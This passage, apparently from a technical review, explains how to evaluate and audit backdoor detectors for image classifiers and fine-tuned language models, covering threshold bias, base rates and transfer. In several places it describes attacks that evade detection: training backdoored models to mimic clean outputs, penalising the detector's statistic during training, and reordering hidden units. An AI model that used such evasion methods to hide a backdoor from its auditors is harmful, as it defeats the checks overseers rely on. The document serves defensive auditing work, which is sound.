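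Selection also helped the distance method somewhat, because the researchers chose its settings partly on these pools, but it can't explain a J of 0.86. Random guessing would get at least 26 of 28 verdicts right about 1.5 times in a million. If 100 detectors gave random verdicts, one for each combination of distance, rule and scored set, the best of them would get at least 26 right about once in 6,600 attempts.

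However, the comparison doesn't show that logits are generally better than SCALE-UP scores. The distance method uses clean reference models both to compute its scores and to set the threshold, while the converted SCALE-UP uses them only for the threshold. The distance method also needs logits, which a provider might not reveal, whereas SCALE-UP needs only predicted labels.

SODA does its own outlier test on the classes, so the researchers didn't choose a threshold for it on these pools, but they did report the best of its recommended settings. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2024) introduced SODA in *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation* and reported that it detected semantic backdoors effectively. In their example, the training set labels green cars as frogs. A green car is an unusual example of a class in the original task, while fruit in the horse class is unrelated to that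 task. This difference might explain some of SODA's low values, though the test didn't examine it.

On the models with backdoors in all ten CIFAR-10 classes, where no class stands out, SODA's J was 0.14 with standard training and 0.21 with the stronger adversarial training. The distance method, which doesn't compare classes, had a J of 1.00 on every scored set except random pixels.

The best set of images to score varied between networks. With standard CIFAR-10 training, test images gave a J of 1.00 on a wide residual network, 0.86 on ConvNeXt and 1.00 on a vision transformer. For generated images, the values were 0.57, 0.21 and 0.86. On ConvNeXt, training images did best, with 0.93. An auditor can compare sets on the reference models, but the J of the best set will be somewhat too high as an estimate for new models, as it is when picking the best of several aggregation rules.

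J can also vary a lot by chance when each pool has only 28 models. On the face-recognition task, using random pixels gave a J of −0.43, or eight correct verdicts out of 28. Guessing would give eight or fewer less than 2% of the time, but the comparison of image sets included 20 values of J, so one this low isn't very surprising.

A high model distance can have causes other than a backdoor. Berta and colleagues say that their method could easily flag a provider who saved money by training for too few epochs, or who ignored the authority's instructions. They add that this isn't necessarily a flaw, since these practices also harm customers, but the authority shouldn't accuse the provider of planting a backdoor based on a high distance alone.

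### A threshold chosen on the judged models

SCALE-UP's J is the highest that any threshold reaches on the 28 models. It equals the one-sided two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap in a given direction between the score distributions of two samples. Even a useless score will nearly always have a positive J, because some threshold will separate the two groups slightly by chance.

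*Crossing the Kolmogorov–Smirnov Boundary* (Cui, Li and Liu, 2025) gives an exact formula for how often this happens. The formula is based on a path through the 28 models, from the highest score to the lowest, that goes up one step for each backdoored model and down one step for each clean one. The height after any step, divided by 14, is the J of a threshold placed just below that model's score. The path has 14 steps in each direction, so it ends where it started.

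If the scores have nothing to do with backdoors, all C(28, 14) = 40,116,600 orders of up and down steps are equally likely. To count the paths that reach height k, reverse every step after the first arrival at k. Each of these paths then ends at 2k instead of 0, and every path that ends at 2k comes from exactly one original path. A path that ends at 2k has 14 + k steps up, so there are C(28, 14 + k) of them, which equals C(28, 14 − k). Therefore

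P(J is at least k/14) = C(28, 14 − k) / C(28, 14)

The formula is easy to check with a smaller pool. Three models of each kind can be ordered in 20 ways, of which 15 give a J of at least 1/3, six give at least 2/3 and one gives 1. These shares are 0.75, 0.3 and 0.05, the same probabilities that Greene and Wellner (2015) list for this case in *Finite sampling inequalities*.

For pools of 14 and 14, a useless score has an average J of 0.20. The next table gives its chance of reaching each value of J when the auditor chooses the threshold on the judged models and when the threshold comes from elsewhere. The figures for the second case come from a table of binomial p-values that Berta and colleagues computed by treating each verdict as a coin toss.

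| J | Correct verdicts | Chance, threshold chosen on the same models | Chance, threshold set elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 16 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| 0.21 | 17 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| 0.29 | 18 | 0.33 | 0.092 |
| 0.36 | 19 | 0.17 | 0.044 |
| 0.43 | 20 | 0.077 | 0.018 |
| 0.50 | 21 | 0.030 | 0.006 |
| 0.57 | 22 | 0.009 | 0.002 |

Berta and colleagues conclude that J values above 0.3 are statistically significant for these pools. That threshold is reasonable for their own method, although leave-one-out verdicts aren't fully independent because they share most of their reference models. The binomial p-values for SCALE-UP are too small. Its J of 0.21 on CIFAR-10 test images is almost exactly the average for a useless score, and even its J of 0.43 on generated images isn't significant at the 5% level.

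These probabilities also don't account for the choice among four aggregation rules. If all four rules were useless, the chance that at least one would reach 0.43 could be as high as 4 × 0.077, or 0.31. For 0.50, the limit is 0.12. The true chances are probably lower, since all four rules use the same SCALE-UP scores and may often agree. To be sure that the chance is below 5%, J would have to be at least 0.57, and none of SCALE-UP's 18 values is that high.

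The formula assumes that no two models have the same score and that the auditor decided in advance that higher scores are more suspicious. Ties leave fewer thresholds to choose from, which can only make a high J less likely, so the probabilities in the table are upper limits when there are ties. Choosing the direction after seeing the scores would raise the probabilities to 0.15 for a J of 0.43 and 0.059 for 0.50. Berta and colleagues don't describe doing this, and SCALE-UP's design suggests that higher scores should be suspicious, at least for the mean.

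Across all 18 SCALE-UP results, J averages 0.25. The 12 results for adversarially trained models average 0.20, which is also the average for a useless score with a single aggregation rule. The six for standard models average 0.36, and the two values of 0.50 on Imagenette might reflect a weak real effect. The results for different scored sets come from the same models, so the 18 results are not independent, and multiplying their p-values would greatly overstate the evidence.

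Choosing the threshold on the same models being judged inflates J less as the pool grows. A useless score averages a J of 0.33 with four models of each kind, 0.20 with 14 and 0.12 with 50. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) points out that J measures effect size without adjusting for sample size. A published J therefore means little unless the number of models and how the threshold was chosen are also reported.

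An auditor can allow for all these choices with a permutation test. The auditor shuffles the labels "clean" and "backdoored" among the 28 models, repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of rule and threshold, and records the best J. The p-value is the share of several thousand such shuffles whose best J is at least as high as the real one. The test accounts for ties and the similarity between rules, and it needs no new models.

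Repeating every choice in each shuffle is essential. Cui and colleagues warn of a similar problem in a related test, which checks whether data follow a normal distribution. When they estimated the distribution's mean and variance from the same data and used the standard cut-off, the test rejected almost none of the truly normal datasets, though it should have rejected 5%. Repeating the estimation in every simulated dataset brought the rate to 4.4%. The shortcut made their test too cautious, but it makes SCALE-UP's results look too good.

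A permutation test only shows whether a score is better than chance. To estimate how well the detector would do on a new model, the auditor needs leave-one-out validation or separate test models. For SCALE-UP, each leave-one-out round must choose both the rule and the threshold using only the other models. Subtracting 0.20 from the published figures isn't a substitute, because the bias is smaller for scores that separate the groups well.

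### Possible reasons for SCALE-UP's weak results

The scored sets contained no known triggered inputs, and SCALE-UP's scores on clean images may give little information about a model. If this were the main problem, the generated images should have helped, because the search is meant to find something like the backdoor content. They had the highest J on standard CIFAR-10 models, at 0.43 against 0.21 and 0.14. But they only tied with the training images on standard Imagenette models, and they had no consistent advantage with adversarial training.

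The type of backdoor may matter even more. Guo and colleagues tested SCALE-UP on triggers added to images, and such triggers tend to override the rest of the image. A model with a semantic backdoor learns to label fruit as horses in much the same way that it learns to label horses, so brightening a photograph of fruit may change its label as easily as brightening an ordinary photograph. If so, SCALE-UP would fail even for an auditor who had the real triggered images.

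Two experiments would help to separate these explanations. The first would run the converted detector on the actual backdoor images, which the researchers have, though a real authority wouldn't. If SCALE-UP still did badly, the lack of triggered inputs couldn't be the main reason. The second would run the detector on clean images, using models with an ordinary patch trigger. If SCALE-UP did well there, the semantic backdoors would be a likely cause of its poor results.

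SCALE-UP's coarse scores make some of the aggregation rules less useful. The maximum will nearly always be 1, and the median can take at most 11 values, so many models will tie. The researchers may therefore have had only two useful rules to choose from, the mean and the standard deviation. The mean is much less coarse, so coarseness can't fully explain their choice.

Averaging over all classes can also hide a change in one of them. Suppose the images in each of ten classes have an average score of 0.35 on a clean model, and a backdoor raises the average for the attacked class to 0.65. The overall mean rises only from 0.35 to 0.38. If the means of clean models have a standard deviation of 0.03, the shift is one standard deviation. If the means are also normally distributed, with the same spread for clean and backdoored models, the best possible threshold has a J of only about 0.38.

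An auditor could instead average the scores within each predicted class and look at the highest average, or at its gap from the others. Because these averages also differ between classes in clean models, the auditor would have to compare each class with the same class in the reference models. None of the four rules that Berta and colleagues tested uses the predicted class.

The distance method avoids another kind of cancellation. If a backdoor makes some images more stable under brightening and others less stable, the mean SCALE-UP score may not change. The distance method compares the two models' logits on each image before combining anything, so a difference in either direction increases the distance.

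### Models trained to hide the backdoor

Leave-one-out still tests each model against others that the same researchers trained in the same way. In a harder test, Berta and colleagues judged a separate set of 25 clean and 25 backdoored Imagenette models. Ten of the backdoored models had ordinary backdoors. The other 15 came from an attacker who knew the detection method and trained them to imitate a clean model's logits on ordinary images. The researchers included only those whose backdoor still worked on at least 25% of its intended inputs.

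The authority had 90 clean and 90 backdoored reference models, some of which also had hidden backdoors. All were adversarially trained with perturbations of up to 4/255. The researchers chose the threshold using all 180 models. In a second version, they used 500 random selections of 14 clean and 14 backdoored models, averaging J over the selections.

| Method and scored set | 28 reference models | 180 reference models |
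|---|---|---|
| Model distance, generated | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Model distance, test | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Test images gave a J of 1.00 on the ordinary Imagenette models with the same training. They did much worse here, where most of the backdoored models imitated a clean model on such images. Performance dropped less with generated images.

With 180 reference models, a J of 0.72 means 43 correct verdicts out of 50, and 0.48 means 37. The advantage of generated images therefore comes from a net difference of six models, but it is consistent with the separate tests on hidden backdoors.

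Using more than six times as many reference models raised J by only 0.04 for generated images and 0.09 for test images. In another experiment, the researchers increased the authority's pool from two models of each kind to 40 and judged 20 separate models. The best results hardly improved once the pool grew beyond a very small size. A pool of 14 models of each kind therefore seems large enough to choose a usable threshold, but too small to measure its FPR precisely.

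The test can work even if the attacker's method doesn't exactly match the authority's guess. When the researchers chose the threshold using only ordinary backdoored models, it still worked well on models with hidden backdoors, provided that they used generated images and the standard deviation. Berta and colleagues call their attack a best effort and say they can't rule out a more successful one.

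They didn't report SCALE-UP's results on the mixed set. The other detectors they tried there did poorly. ULP, which trains a classifier on the reference models, had a J of 0.28 when it used all 180. It assumes the suspect models have the same trigger as the reference models, which wasn't true here. K-Arm, which looks for small triggers, again had a J of 0.

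## Checking a verdict before acting on it

Most of a detector's flags can be wrong even when its error rates are low, and those rates may not hold for the model an auditor wants to judge. Both problems are easier to deal with before the auditor rejects the model or accuses its provider.

### Prevalence

The chance that a flagged model has a backdoor depends on the prevalence, which is the share of audited models that have backdoors. Suppose ten of 1,000 models have backdoors, and the detector has a model-level TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. It should flag nine of the ten backdoored models and about 50 of the 990 clean ones, so only about 15% of the flagged models have backdoors. If 200 of the 1,000 models have backdoors, it should flag 180 of them and 40 clean models, so about 82% of the flagged models have backdoors.

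For a prevalence P, the share of correct flags is

P × TPR / (P × TPR + (1 − P) × FPR)

The table uses the same TPR and FPR throughout.

| Prevalence | Flagged models with a backdoor | Unflagged models with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 49% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 82% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 95% | 9.5% |

Published tests usually resemble the last row. Roughly half of the 19,264 models that Reese and colleagues describe had backdoors, as did half of those in the EntropyScan test. EntropyScan's precision of 1.000 doesn't apply to a pool where backdoors are rare. If its true FPR is 3%, which the test can't rule out, only about a quarter of its flags would be correct at a prevalence of 1%.

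An auditor rarely knows the prevalence, so it makes sense to try several plausible values. The value might be higher for models from an anonymous uploader than for models from an established supplier. Even at a prevalence of 1%, a flag raises the chance of a backdoor to 15%, which justifies more testing but is weak grounds for accusing anyone.

### Harmless training differences

Something other than a backdoor may have raised the score. The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* wrongly flagged two clean models because a low learning rate had raised their scores. That detector scores weights instead of inputs, but setting a threshold for input scores involves the same problem.

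The method subtracts a clean reference model's weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. It then standardises each token's value using differences between pairs of clean models. The model score is the highest standardised value across all tokens and the early layers. The threshold is the highest score among held-out clean models.

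The clean models first used to measure the false positive rate were all trained with the same recipe, so the problem appeared only when the test included other learning rates. A low learning rate changes the weights less, so the difference between the suspect and the reference probably came mostly from the reference's own changes. That difference doesn't look like the difference between two ordinarily trained models, so the usual standardisation no longer fits.

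The correction rescales each model's weight changes to a typical size before the subtraction. If clean training usually produces a change of size 2 in some layer and the suspect's change has size 0.5, the correction multiplies the suspect's change by 4. It corrects only for the size of the changes. The correction removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in a run of 50 suspects. But the test included only six clean models, so the true false positive rate could be as high as 39%.

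An auditor who scores inputs can look for the same failure by training a few clean models with different learning rates, numbers of epochs and class balances, then checking whether any cross the threshold. In TrojAI, Reese and colleagues found that many detectors worked well across different architectures and source datasets but were extremely sensitive to learning rates, epochs and the model's accuracy. False alarms also sometimes increased when clean models had more adversarial training.

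Some clean models have weaknesses that behave much like backdoors. A model trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to associate grass with cows, and someone could exploit that shortcut even though nobody planted it. The auditor may still want to reject such a model, but because of the weakness rather than any tampering.

A clean model may also have seen the trigger in training without learning any hidden behaviour. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained a control for each of their backdoored language models, using the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranks tokens by how strongly fine-tuning taught the model to respond to them. It ranked the trigger first or second in some backdoored models, but just as high in their controls. A company's model might react to the company's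 product codes in the same way. Comparing it with clean reference models that had never seen those codes wouldn't reveal the false alarm.

### Transfer to other models

A threshold can also fail when the suspect model differs in size or family from the models used to set it. Lelle tested this with the two scores from the battery of candidate triggers, the outlier gap and the mean attack rate. Adapters for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters gave thresholds of 0.025 for the gap and 0.008 for the mean.

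Both thresholds correctly classified all four adapters for Llama 3.2 1B, a model from another family. The clean adapter had a gap of 0.012 and a mean of 0.005, while the three backdoored ones had gaps of at least 0.168 and means of at least 0.149. The gap threshold also correctly classified one clean and six backdoored adapters for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

These scores may transfer well because they measure how often a prefix changes the answer, a rate that should be close to zero for a clean adapter of any size. But the two tests included only two clean adapters in total, so their results are consistent with a false positive rate as high as 78%.

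Lelle also tried a weight-based score, which is the standard deviation of the size of the weight changes across an adapter's parts. The next table shows this score in units of 0.0001. An adapter's rank determines how many parameters it has. The last column applies the first row's threshold of 1.052 to every group.

| Base model and adapter rank | Clean adapters | Backdoored adapters | AUC | Clean / backdoored flagged |
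|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 16 | 1.024–1.052 | 1.062–1.119 | 1.000 | 0 of 4 / 30 of 30 |
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 8 | 0.775–0.813 | 0.829–0.855 | 1.000 | 0 of 3 / 0 of 3 |
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 32 | 1.255–1.281 | 1.304–1.343 | 1.000 | 3 of 3 / 3 of 3 |
| Qwen 7B, rank 16 | 0.578–0.632 | 0.573–0.642 | 0.645 | 0 of 4 / 0 of 19 |

At ranks 8 and 32, the score still separates the groups perfectly, but the old threshold has a J of 0. The auditor can fix this by using clean adapters of the same rank to find a new threshold. The adapter's configuration file normally lists its rank.

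On the 7B model, a new threshold wouldn't help much because the scores of clean and backdoored adapters overlap. The backdoor raised the average score by only about a quarter of the clean adapters' standard deviation, compared with about four standard deviations on the smaller model. The random seed affected scores more than the backdoor did. Every adapter trained with seed 42 scored higher than every adapter trained with seed 1, whether or not it had a backdoor.

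If the first statistic fails, testing many others on a few models can produce a perfect score by luck. On Llama, the original weight statistic had an AUC of 0.556, but four others reached 1.000 on three clean and three backdoored adapters. Lelle had defined 19 candidate statistics. A useless statistic has a 10% chance of perfectly separating three models from three others in one direction or the other, so about two of 19 useless statistics would do so by luck. Lelle rightly calls the four perfect scores a weak guarantee.

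Before judging a suspect model, an auditor should run a few clean models of the same type and size through the detector. This will reveal a badly placed threshold, but the auditor also needs backdoored models of that type to check whether the score still separates them from clean ones.

### How the detector was tested

The auditor should also check whether the published error rates come from models that the detector's designers hadn't used to choose its settings. Choosing a threshold on the same models used to test a detector makes the detector look more accurate than it is, as happened with SCALE-UP.

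TrojAI used three separate sets of models to develop and evaluate detectors. Teams developed their detectors on a public training set and submitted them for scoring on a hidden test set. Because teams could resubmit after about 12 hours and gradually adapt to the test set, the organisers kept a third, holdout set to check for this. In the February 2021 image round, three early submissions from one team did very well on the training set and poorly on the other two. The team's next submission did worse on the training set but better on both hidden sets. The organisers saw no sign that teams had adapted to the test set.

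Even if the calibration and test models are separate, they may share random seeds, as they easily could in a study like Lelle's. The test then won't show how well the detector works on models with new seeds, so it's safer to keep all the models with the same seed on one side of the split.

The test should also include backdoors of different strengths. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) varied the share of poisoned data, the learning rate and the number of epochs. Detectors that worked well on moderately trained backdoors often failed on backdoors trained much more lightly or intensively. On one dataset, the accuracy of a detector called Meta Classifier fell from 100% to 0%.

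Reese and colleagues report a similar problem with a language-model round that admitted only backdoors with attack success rates above 95%. Four teams' detectors reached an AUC of 1.0 on the official test. On 12 backdoored models that hadn't met the requirement, their results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, though, weaker backdoors reduced the AUC by a median of less than 0.05, so a weak backdoor isn't always harder to detect.

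An attacker who knows how the detector works may be able to evade it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* tested this by training eight models with the detector's statistic added to the training objective as a penalty. The detector didn't name the trigger in any of them, and the backdoor worked every time. The trigger still ranked first in at least one part of each network, but the detector takes the maximum score across all parts, and other tokens scored higher elsewhere. Reporting the top token from each part would have found the trigger in all eight models, but the study didn't measure how many false alarms this would cause.

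Using two kinds of detector makes evasion harder. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that comparisons of outputs or activations could easily fail if training penalised the model for giving the backdoor's words any probability on clean inputs. This penalty had little effect on comparisons of weights, but those failed when the attacker reordered the network's hidden units, and no single method withstood both attacks.

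Published evaluations often leave out such tests. Abad and colleagues reviewed published defences and found that researchers considered an attacker who knew the defence in only about 58% of cases, and reported running time in about 5%. About 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, while only about 20% were tested on the much larger ImageNet-1K. The five attacks tested most often all dated from 2021 or earlier.

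Abad and colleagues also ran some defences themselves. When they repeated one experiment ten times, the attack success rate fluctuated considerably for more than half of the defences, so they recommend reporting the spread over several runs. In a separate experiment, they tested three model-level detectors on ten poisoned models. The detectors caught successful BadNets attacks but missed Narcissus, which poisons images without changing their labels. They included no clean models, so the experiment gives no FPR, even though they criticise papers in the same review for neglecting clean models.

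Error rates measured on a small pool of models also need confidence intervals. Suppose a detector catches 13 of 14 backdoored models and flags one of 14 clean ones, for a J of 0.86. The 95% confidence intervals are 66% to 99.8% for the TPR and 0.2% to 34% for the FPR. If 20% of models are backdoored, the measured rates imply that 76% of flags are correct. With the lowest TPR and highest FPR in those intervals, only 33% would be correct.

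### After a flag

The auditor can start with the inputs that scored highest and look for something they share. This would show, for instance, that Lelle's Llama adapters responded to the opening "per" rather than the whole citation. In the two adapters with the strongest backdoors, prefixes starting with the lowercase word "per" worked 96% and 89% of the time on average, compared with 10% and 6% for prefixes that didn't start with "per". Even the nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" worked on 85% to 90% of prompts. A version of the trigger in capitals worked only 8% and 5% of the time, which suggests the adapters had learned a particular token.

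High-scoring inputs may share a harmless feature, such as poor lighting. If they score similarly high on a clean reference model, their scores are weak evidence of a backdoor.

The next step is to try to recover a trigger. For an ordinary backdoor activated by "Quartz ledger:", the method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* identified "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small language models. The auditor then has to run the suspect model with phrases containing the identified token and see whether its behaviour changes, because the method also identified the trigger in a model whose backdoor no longer worked, and the controls trained by Petrowitsch and colleagues show that a high rank can come from harmless training.

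An auditor who has tried many candidate triggers should test the best ones on new prompts. Suppose 20,000 harmless phrases each have a 5% chance of changing the answer to any prompt. If the auditor tries each phrase on 20 prompts, about seven phrases will change at least six answers by chance. On 100 new prompts, each of those seven should change only about five answers, whereas a real trigger with a 30% success rate should change about 30. Running the same phrases on a clean model helps rule out those that would confuse almost any model.

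Repeating the whole audit on fresh inputs, with the same threshold, checks whether the original inputs happened to be unusual. It is much less useful for detecting false alarms caused by differences between clean models. In the earlier example with 200 inputs, the scores within a model had a standard deviation of 1, and the clean models' true averages had a standard deviation of 0.1. If the threshold flags 1% of clean models, a clean model that has been flagged once has about a 24% chance of being flagged again on 200 new inputs, because its true average is probably high.

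If a second detector had the same TPR of 90% and FPR of 5%, and its errors were independent of the first's, a flag from it would raise the chance of a backdoor from 15% to 77% at a prevalence of 1%. Two detectors that react to a low learning rate don't have independent errors, so the second should use a different kind of evidence. A phrase that reliably switches on harmful behaviour in the suspect model but not in comparable clean models is better evidence than either score.

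### After a clean verdict

A clean verdict lowers the chance that a model has a backdoor of a kind the detector can catch. In the example where 1% of models have a backdoor, about 0.1% of unflagged models still have one. Most of the reassurance comes from backdoors being rare to begin with, since the chance was only 1% before the verdict.

A clean verdict may provide no reassurance about some kinds of backdoor. If a detector flags 5% of models with a certain kind of backdoor and also 5% of clean models, a model that passes is as likely to have that kind of backdoor as it was before the test. Theoretical work cited by Petrowitsch and colleagues shows that an attacker can, in principle, make a backdoor undetectable, so no detector can rule out every backdoor.

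The verdict also covers only the version the auditor tested. If the provider later fine-tunes the model or adds an adapter, the auditor needs to test it again.

### What an audit report should state

An audit report should contain enough detail for another auditor to repeat the test and judge how much weight the verdict deserves:

- the exact version of the model, and what access the auditor had to it
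- the per-input score, the scored set and the aggregation rule, including any alternatives that the auditor tried
- the model score, the threshold and how the auditor chose the threshold
- the number of clean and backdoored reference models, and how their training differed from the suspect's
- the model-level TPR and FPR on separate test models, with intervals and the kinds of backdoor tested
- the chance of a backdoor given the verdict, for several plausible values of the prevalence
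- the results of any follow-up tests, including failed attempts to find a trigger
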